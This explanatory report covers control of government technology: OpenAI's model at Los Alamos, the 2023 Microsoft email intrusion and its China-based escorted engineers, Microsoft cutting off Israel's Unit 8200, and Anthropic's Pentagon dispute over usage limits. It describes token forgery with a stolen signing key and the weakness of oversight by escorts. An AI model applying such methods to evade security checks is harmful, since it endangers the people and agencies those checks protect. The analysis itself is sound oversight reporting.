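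In 2013 Congress set up a panel to examine the arrangement. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, who had run Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. Augustine told a House subcommittee in March 2014 that the "NNSA experiment" had failed, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). Mies called the governance model "fundamentally flawed", according to Schneider and Jacobson's *Governance Panel to Congress* (2014). But in their prepared statements, published as the *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, the two men said that the current viability of the nuclear deterrent was not in question.

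The final report, *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise*, made 19 recommendations. The National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* quotes the panel's main conclusion, that the existing structures and many of the practices were "inefficient and ineffective" and put the enterprise at risk over the long term. The panel traced much of the trouble to overlapping headquarters staffs and unclear authority. Officials in both bodies could raise objections or demand information, often without being responsible for getting the work done. The panel also thought relations with the operators had broken down. The government had originally hired the operators for their judgement, but its inspectors were now checking individual transactions.

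The panel wanted Congress to fold NNSA back into the department and make the secretary clearly responsible for the weapons mission. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* (2014) reported that it also wanted to replace the operators' yearly award fees with fixed ones, because it believed the scoring had encouraged both sides to concentrate on the score. This advice calls for some caution because it suited the operators, and Lockheed Martin, Augustine's former company, was running Sandia at the time. However, the panel's members came from both parties and were unanimous.

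The panel found too much federal supervision at the laboratories, and the accident board found too little supervision of the drums. Both can be right, because two sets of officials can require many reports and approvals without any of them having the time or the knowledge of chemistry to notice that a procedure calls for the wrong absorbent. One reviewer who understood nitrates and had the authority to hold up a shipment was needed, and adding a third set of officials would not obviously have helped.

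Congress did not fold NNSA back into the department. Augustine (2016) told another House committee, 15 months after the report, that events since then had confirmed the panel's thinking, and again asked the White House, Congress and the department to act. Congress created a second panel that year, under the National Academies, to track reform. The new panel credited NNSA with several steps to address the criticisms. In March 2018 it still thought the agency's new head should "urgently and personally" lead work on a ten-year plan for the whole enterprise, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Should Publish Plan for 'Entire Nuclear Security Enterprise'* (2018). A later report from the panel had a chapter called "Progress, but Continuing Concerns". The reviews suggest that NNSA improved how it worked with the laboratories, but the structure the first panel had condemned stayed in place.

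### OpenAI's model on Venado

In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. The government owns Venado. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 3,480 Nvidia processors, and Triad's staff run it for NNSA.

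Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that an OpenAI representative delivered the weights of a model called o3 in May 2025, carrying them in locked metal briefcases and accompanied by armed security. The Venado supercomputer is air-gapped, so a newer version presumably has to arrive the same way.

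By late August the machine was on a classified network and running o3, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory listed the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among the machine's uses. OpenAI's announcement had described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing weapons and materials. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, described broader possibilities to Keating, including a less reactive high explosive and weapons components that are cheaper to make. Both descriptions can cover the same research, since an explosive that doesn't go off when dropped is safer. But Lang was plainly describing weapons design, which a reader of OpenAI's announcement might not have expected.

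OpenAI kept one channel into the classified work. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* quotes its promise that researchers with security clearances would provide "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety. If those researchers see real work, this is more than Anthropic had under its arrangement for Claude, at least as the court described it. The promise doesn't establish that they read any prompts or can refuse a use.

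The table sets the model beside the laboratory's ordinary weapons work. For that work, the nearest equivalent of the weights is the weapons designs.

| Kind of control | Ordinary weapons work | OpenAI's model on Venado |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The government owns the designs; the operator's staff look after them | OpenAI supplied a copy that sits on the government's machine; the terms on which the laboratory holds it are not public |
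| Approving or replacing a version | NNSA and the Pentagon approve changes to a weapon | Only OpenAI can supply a new version; who must approve it is not public |
| Granting user access | The government grants clearances; the operator assigns people to projects | Presumably Triad, under NNSA's rules |
| Seeing prompts and logs | The operator and NNSA | Presumably Triad and NNSA; what OpenAI's cleared staff see is not public |
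| Setting permitted uses | NNSA | NNSA, with some review by OpenAI; any usage policy in the contract is not public |
| Shutting the system off | NNSA or the operator can stop work | Triad can stop the machine; whether OpenAI can withdraw permission to use the model is not public |

Microsoft's role is even less clear. The company appears in the January 2025 announcements but not in the laboratory's account of the August launch or in Keating's article. It may have only helped install the software, or it may still support it. This matters because a company that maintains the software could have access to the weights or the logs, and would share responsibility if something went wrong.

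The laboratory can decide how Venado is used. When it moved the machine to the secure network, some unclassified research projects lost access, and it planned two new supercomputers partly to make up for that. It has less control over how much its scientists rely on the model. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

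For eighty years the government has owned the designs at Los Alamos and hired contractors to look after them, but with o3 it owns only the computer and has the model on loan from OpenAI. Aric Hagberg, who leads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Keating that for the first time on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

Ownership would become harder to sort out if the laboratory trained o3 further on its secret data. Keating writes that results from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests now serve as training data for AI, though he does not say that anyone has used them to change OpenAI's model. If someone did, the new weights would contain both OpenAI's property and information that OpenAI may not lawfully take away. OpenAI could then own most of the model, but its engineers without security clearances would not be allowed to inspect it.

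## Microsoft's cloud for the US government: the 2023 intrusion and the China-based engineers

OpenAI's model at Los Alamos runs on a machine that the government owns. When an agency rents email or storage from Microsoft, however, the company owns the data centres, writes the software and employs the engineers, so the agency depends on what Microsoft tells it or lets it see. In 2023, hackers linked to China got into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of senior US officials. Two years later, journalists revealed that Microsoft engineers in China had been helping to maintain Pentagon systems for about a decade.

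### A signing key from 2016

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is. The system signs the token with a secret cryptographic key, and the mail server lets in anyone whose token has a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

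A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had such a key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. It also had no alarm to alert staff when an old key was still active.

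The stolen key was a consumer key, which should not have opened government mailboxes. But at customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys through one shared service, without properly updating the software that told them apart. Exchange Online, its hosted email service for organisations, therefore accepted tokens that the hackers had signed with the consumer key. With the key and this flaw, they could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

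The group selectively targeted mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, which it entered in May and June 2023. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, some from staff who were preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

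### The log that the State Department paid for

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual patterns in a log of which programs opened mail. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence, which the department had bought. In mid-June the alert flagged activity that could have been innocent. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

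Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to have nothing to do with the break-in. Microsoft worked out on 26 June that someone was forging tokens.

The Commerce Department did not have the premium licence and learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the better log, but could not supply that log's earlier entries because it had never collected them. It first told Commerce that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but audit records it provided later showed that they had had access since 6 June. Microsoft also shared some data from its own monitoring, but not enough for Commerce to assess the damage fully.

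With free access to the log, the Commerce Department could have checked for itself which messages the hackers had opened. But free access would not have let every agency catch the hackers. The State Department had three years' experience with this kind of alert, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail.

Microsoft had most of the information and was the only party that could identify most of the victims. It also had the most important authority, because no customer could cancel the key or repair the flaw. Microsoft was responsible for protecting the key, since cloud providers are usually responsible for their own identity systems. Agencies were responsible for monitoring their own accounts, but Commerce lacked the records it needed to do so, though it could suspend the affected mailboxes and collect their users' devices.

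### What the review board concluded

The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and industry, and it relied on voluntary cooperation. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The board's best evidence was that Microsoft's competitors had already built defences that Microsoft lacked. Industry researchers link Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies. After that campaign, Google rebuilt its identity system to record the tokens it issued, where possible, so that it could reject any others. Amazon's system gives each customer separate keys for its users, which limits what a thief can do with one of them.

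The board also criticised how Microsoft explained the theft. In September 2023 the company said in a blog post that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The board rightly disagreed, because customers could have believed for six months that Microsoft knew how the hackers had got in. The company still didn't know when the board finished its review, and it lacked the logs that might have shown how they did it.

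Microsoft deserves credit for its response after the State Department reported the intrusion. By early July it had cancelled the key, fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys. The FBI told the board that the company's help had been critically important, and the board said Microsoft had cooperated fully. In November 2023 Microsoft launched a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), who represented the National Security Agency on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen "significant effort" to fix old weaknesses. A Microsoft executive later took responsibility for the hack at a congressional hearing, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica.

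Microsoft also stopped charging extra for detailed security logs, which it had done "until recently", according to the board's report. The board urged every provider that still charged extra to stop. It recommended that providers record all access to customers' data, including access by the providers themselves, keep those records for at least six months and give them to customers free of charge. It also wanted FedRAMP to require free logs. The board had found that the government's existing rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys and tokens, so a provider could pass the government's reviews with a weakness like Microsoft's.

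On 20 January 2025, before the board could check on the changes, the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the board's, citing "the misuse of resources". TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that his memo did not mention the board by name. The board had been investigating the hacking of nine US telecommunications companies by another group linked to China, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It had no power to compel anyone, but it had got Microsoft to correct a public statement that the company had left unchanged for months.

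FedRAMP, which can refuse to approve a service, also had difficulty examining Microsoft's cloud. In 2020 its reviewers asked for diagrams of how Microsoft encrypts data in GCC High, a suite of services for sensitive government information. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* reports that in late 2024 the reviewers still had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the suite anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it.

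### Escorts for engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers abroad, including some in China, to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft called the arrangement "digital escorting". An engineer took on a maintenance job through an online ticket and met an escort, a US citizen with a security clearance, in a video call. The engineer sent commands, and the escort copied them into the Pentagon's system.

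Many escorts were former military personnel who worked for staffing companies. One company, Insight Global, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. It required a Secret clearance but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. An escort there said anonymously that a team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," the escort said.

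Some of these unclassified systems held information at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations, so the Pentagon's "US persons" rule applied to anyone handling the data. Microsoft formally complied because only the escort had access to the system, while the engineer could only give instructions. Indy Crowley, a former Microsoft manager, called escorting "the path of least resistance". He said that Pentagon officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans to do the work directly, and that he had replied that this would make the cloud prohibitively expensive for the government.

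The idea had a precedent in federal guidance on repairs at government sites. The guidance allows a technician who is foreign or has no clearance to work if escorted by someone who has a clearance and is "technically qualified". It was meant to keep technicians from seeing sensitive information, and an escort with modest skills can probably manage that. Stopping a harmful command is harder, because the escort has to understand the command about as well as the engineer who wrote it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

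Microsoft told ProPublica that it had other defences: it trained its escorts, a US employee reviewed requests, and automated checks looked for weaknesses in code. Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and pointed out that each session was recorded and had a witness. Crowley also made a reasonable argument about consistency. He had asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written another supplier's software, and the official could not be sure. But a supplier can test finished software for weeks before a customer installs it, whereas an escort had to judge commands during the session.

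ProPublica found no evidence that an engineer had used the arrangement to spy or cause damage. That is only mildly reassuring, because some of the escorts who were supposed to notice such activity said they couldn't.

### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft said that it had disclosed escorting to the government and that the government had approved it. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted in February to DISA, the Pentagon's cloud assessor. Two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan says that when "non-screened personnel" ask for access, a screened operator escorts them. It doesn't mention China or foreign engineers, or say that escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

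So Microsoft had disclosed that escorts existed but left out the fact most likely to alarm the Pentagon. DISA accepted the plan, and there is no public sign that it asked who the unscreened people were. ProPublica recounted in July 2026 that when it first called, a DISA spokesman asked more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew about escorting. The agency acknowledged the practice only after the reporter, on Microsoft's advice, suggested searching the plan for the word "escort".

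John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer, said he probably should have known. He had also served on the Cyber Safety Review Board and did not recall it ever discussing escorts.

| Party | Information | Authority | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer abroad | Knew what the commands would do | Could propose commands but not enter them | To fix the fault |
| Escort | Saw every command but often could not judge it | Could end the session and report it | To protect data and prevent harm |
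| Microsoft | Knew where its engineers were and what escorts earned | Chose the staffing model | To obey the rule on personnel and describe its safeguards |
| Kratos, the outside assessor that Microsoft paid | Had seen demonstrations of escorting; did not say whether it knew that engineers were abroad | Could report problems to the government | To check the security controls |
| DISA | Had a plan that mentioned escorts but no countries | Could reject the plan or revoke the authorisation | To judge whether the protection was good enough |

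The Pentagon received at least one direct warning. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about the escorts to a Pentagon hotline and wrote to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, then closed the case and referred it to DISA's management. Schiller was right about the escorts, but he also held some far-fetched theories about Microsoft and China, which may have made him easier to dismiss.

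### A letter, new rules and a law

Within days of the first report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain Pentagon systems, as ProPublica reported. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for that work. The company had also used them on systems at other departments, including Justice, Treasury and Commerce, and suggested it would stop this too.

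In late August Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, this warning was less serious than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had put anything harmful in the code. Hegseth said that Microsoft had designed the programme "to comply with contracting rules", which partly supports the company's defence.

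The Pentagon changed those rules in September. ProPublica reported that they now allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems, and that escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they supervise. Providers must log who gave each command, who escorted them and which country the engineer came from. Engineers from other foreign countries can still do the work with an escort, despite Hegseth's "never". Requiring qualified escorts addresses the original weakness more directly than banning particular countries does, but it also brings back the cost that Microsoft had wanted to avoid.

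In December Congress put the ban into law through the annual defence act, which requires the defence secretary to keep people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the Pentagon's cloud. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* notes that the ban covers indirect as well as direct access, so Microsoft could no longer argue that an engineer who only dictates commands has no access.

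The Pentagon has said little publicly about its reviews. By late August 2025 it had completed a first review of technology companies' use of foreign staff, but it would say only that it had identified "possible actions". It did not respond when ProPublica asked at the end of December about the audit and the investigation of the engineers in China. The defence act required Hegseth to brief the congressional defence committees on the changes by 1 June 2026, so committee members may know more than the public.

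## Israel's military and its cloud providers: one service cut off, one contract against cutting off

An Israeli intelligence unit was reportedly storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had not known this until journalists reported it, and then cut off part of the service. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli government, but their contract reportedly forbids such a cutoff.

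### A million calls an hour

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's rough equivalent of the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit had been storing a vast archive of intercepted calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* is based on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

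According to these sources, the unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store everyone's calls. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure. The unit could then store the calls of millions of people in the West Bank and Gaza, and aimed for "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often provided grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources also said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance.

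The leaked documents are better evidence of the amount of data than of its contents. They suggest that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands in July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units bought Azure services, and the documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian article, quoted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*, put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes. The claims about airstrikes and arrests come from anonymous sources.

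Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records seven weeks later.

### What Microsoft could see

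In May 2025, after an earlier review in which it interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed an archive on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands.

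After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. The investigators used only Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open any of the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the records supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. They showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services.

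Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". He did not say whether encryption would also have prevented access.

A cloud provider has to measure a customer's usage to bill for it. It can therefore tell how much data a subscription holds, where the data is stored and which AI services the customer pays for, but not whether a recording is of a militant or a civilian. Even so, Microsoft had good reason to ask why a military intelligence unit needed thousands of terabytes of storage.

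Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel may have known what the unit was storing. An intelligence source told the journalists that executives at the company's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was out of space and that the files were audio. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source said. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) went further in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), writing that the first review had cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people had told the reviewers the least. Microsoft has not confirmed this publicly. If it is true, people within the company had the information it needed, but the executives at headquarters who could decide to act on it did not.

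### The services that Microsoft disabled

Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. He did not list them or name the unit. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*, reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service. The company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been acceptable. The ministry kept its other Microsoft products, and Smith said Microsoft would continue its work on Israel's cybersecurity.

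By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian reported that they appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the August article. According to the extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology*, intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the army answered the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft later mentioned the plan but cited only public reporting, so it isn't established that Amazon received the data. There is no public evidence that the surveillance ended after Microsoft cut off its services for the archive.

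### What Google and Amazon reportedly signed

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to Israel's government agencies, security services and military. The contract runs for an initial seven years, and Israel can extend it. In October 2025, the same three news organisations reported on its terms, using leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry. The documents include a finalised copy of the contract, according to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, The Wire's republication of +972's version.

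Under the reported terms, Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel violates their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. If they suspend or restrict its use anyway, Israel can sue them and collect heavy penalties. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Israeli law is therefore the main limit on how the government uses the cloud, much as US law is under the any-lawful-use terms that the Pentagon later wanted from AI developers.

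The other unusual term concerns foreign demands for data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US law enforcement can make an American provider hand over data stored abroad, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer. Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel under Nimbus. This helps keep the data away from European regulators, but the US law still applies to it.

So Israel reportedly asked for a coded warning. Within 24 hours of handing over data under a gag order, the company must pay Israel a four-digit sum in shekels, starting with the requesting country's telephone code and filled out with zeros. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 would mean Italy, whose code is 39. If the gag order forbids even that signal, the company pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), and Israel learns that its data has been handed over but not to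 whom.

Several lawyers told the Guardian that such a payment could breach a US gag order, while others thought it might comply with the letter of the law. Israeli officials had also noted that their demands "might collide" with US law.

| Reported term | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension over how Israel uses the service | Leaked Finance Ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations | Google would not say which demands it had accepted; Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent |
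| No restriction on the kind of data Israel stores | The leaked terms and a source familiar with the drafting | No specific answer from either company |
| Coded payments about foreign data requests | The leaked documents, including the contract | Google called the idea that it would evade its legal duties "categorically wrong"; Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders; Israel called the suggestion that it makes companies break the law "baseless" |
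| Special use policies for Israel, in place of Google's general cloud terms | An earlier report by the Intercept | Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply |

None of these replies denies that the clauses exist. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent a coded payment. Israel's Finance Ministry confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" that protect the country's vital interests, but it keeps the contract confidential, so outsiders can't check the exact wording.

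### Knowing about a use and being free to stop it

Microsoft could have ended the service at any time, because it controlled the machines and its terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. It did so only after the archive had reportedly been running for about three years, since until then nobody with the authority to act knew, or admitted to knowing, what was in it.

Better information would make less difference for Google and Amazon. If Amazon found the same archive on its own servers, it could complain to Israel, but under the reported terms it could not suspend the service without breaking the contract. Amazon also says it has no "visibility" into its customers' workloads, so it may not know if such an archive is there.

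Google and Amazon still run the machines under the Nimbus contract, and either could switch them off and accept the lawsuit and penalties. A foreign court could also order a company to do so, and the company would then have to break either the order or the contract. The contract makes it expensive for the companies to cut off service on their own initiative, which Israeli officials feared they might do under pressure from employees or shareholders.

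It also makes another provider's refusal less effective. A customer can lose Microsoft's storage without much harm if it can move to a competitor that has promised never to cut it off. Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft, reportedly in part because they were willing to accept these terms.

### The end of Microsoft's inquiry

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that his departure followed an internal investigation into whether Microsoft's Israeli staff were open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of the company's systems. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too, and Microsoft temporarily placed the subsidiary under Microsoft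 France.

On 4 June Microsoft announced that the Covington inquiry was complete. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* said the findings had not changed since September and that nobody had read the ministry's content at any point. It did not mention the departures in Israel.

Microsoft promised closer reviews before it signs national security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, and more guidance for employees. It has also given employees a channel for reporting concerns, anonymously if they wish. The most relevant change may be to how Microsoft oversees staff with security clearances from foreign governments. An employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a system is for but be legally barred from telling a manager in another country. Better guidance can clarify what these employees may report, but Microsoft can't release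 them from Israeli secrecy law.

These measures should help Microsoft ask questions earlier and hear from its own staff. But they don't let it inspect a customer's files, so it will still depend on usage records, employees and journalists.

The ministry has been reducing its dependence on Microsoft. According to Globes, military computing units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale and mostly for simpler products such as desktop software.

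### Should a provider be able to refuse?

Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. In *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), Human Rights Watch published a letter in which it, Amnesty International and others asked the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. IHRB makes a similar argument based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It interprets them to mean that a company in a conflict zone should treat involvement in gross abuses as a legal risk, and should consider ending the relationship if it can't prevent the harm.

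The people whose calls the unit recorded had no say in Microsoft's contract and little chance of challenging the surveillance, so Microsoft was one of the few parties able to interrupt it. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, sees the case as a sign that technology companies are gaining power to limit state surveillance.

That power is also a reason for unease. Microsoft judged a military customer without reading the data in question, while facing bad publicity and employee protests. It heard the ministry's side, but it was enforcing its own rules and made the final decision itself. Smith told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country", meaning that it may choose what it sells. An Israeli official could use the same words to argue that a foreign company should not decide which intelligence an army at war may keep. Bet Levi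 (2025) wrote in *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* that the decision raised questions about the army's dependence on American firms and its ability to operate in Gaza.

A government has good reason to want a service that no supplier can withdraw overnight. Nimbus also serves civilian agencies, so a sudden cut-off could hurt people who have nothing to do with surveillance. Notice, time to move the data and protection for essential services would address that concern without a promise never to suspend anything, since Microsoft stopped particular services while leaving Israel's cyber defences alone. Under Nimbus as reported, the Israeli government both carries out the surveillance and makes the law that limits it.

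Israel could also have kept the archive on its own machines. One source told the journalists that buying servers would have cost much less than moving the data to Microsoft, although others said the military's servers could not hold it all. Unit 8200 went ahead with Microsoft even though the government knew that relying on a foreign cloud was risky. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting service to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law.

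## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Microsoft could cut off part of its service to Israel's defence ministry because the ministry's data was stored on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic's model, Claude, ran on classified networks that other organisations operated, so Anthropic could limit the Pentagon's use of it only by contract. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up those limits. Anthropic kept two of them, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed it to exclude Claude from military systems. Two federal courts have since ruled on the designation, with opposite results.

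### What Anthropic supplied and what it could still control

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of who controlled what is an order Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. Its technical details come from Anthropic's uncontested sworn statements. The government had helped run the tests described in the statements, so it would probably have known if they were wrong, and its lawyers cited one of the statements to support their own case.

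Anthropic's role in deployment was to supply a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud providers and the Pentagon tested the model with prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic's only part in the testing was to respond to their feedback. A version that passed stayed unchanged. Engineers can't patch Claude as they can ordinary software, so any change required Anthropic to train a new model and the Pentagon to test and approve it.

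The table applies the six kinds of control to Claude Gov.

| Kind of control | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Owned the model but could not reach the deployed copy | Ran the deployed copy |
| Approving or replacing a version | Was the only source of new versions | Tested each version and decided whether and when to deploy it |
| Granting user access | No role that the court described | Presumably decided who got an account |
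| Seeing prompts and logs | Could see neither the prompts nor the monitor's risk scores | Had the prompts, and presumably the scores |
| Setting permitted uses | Set a usage policy, which bound users by contract only | Decided everything else, within the law |
| Shutting the system off | Could not shut down a deployed model | Could stop using it at any time |

So Anthropic had more power over future versions of Claude than over the one in use.

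By January 2026 the usage policy that Anthropic's partners had accepted for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that select and kill people without human control.

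For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, approved Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, and signed a two-year agreement with the company. The government's records contain no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before the end of February 2026.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The dispute began in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar term into every contract for AI services.

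Anthropic agreed to drop everything except the two prohibitions. From early December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged draft contract language, and Judge Lin found their tone consistently respectful.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In an email of 15 January, he told Michael that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

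That description fits the objection about weapons better than the one about surveillance. A developer has good evidence about where its model makes mistakes, and the Pentagon could check this evidence with its own tests. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind the technology is a political question, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on it. A company may still refuse to sell something for political reasons, but it then has a weaker claim to be giving the customer technical advice.

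### A phone call and a remark to a contractor

Michael wrote in a four-page memo dated 2 March 2026 that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The memo became the Pentagon's main justification for the designation. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Michael later told the court that his claim referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company and ask in real time for an exception to either of the two prohibitions.

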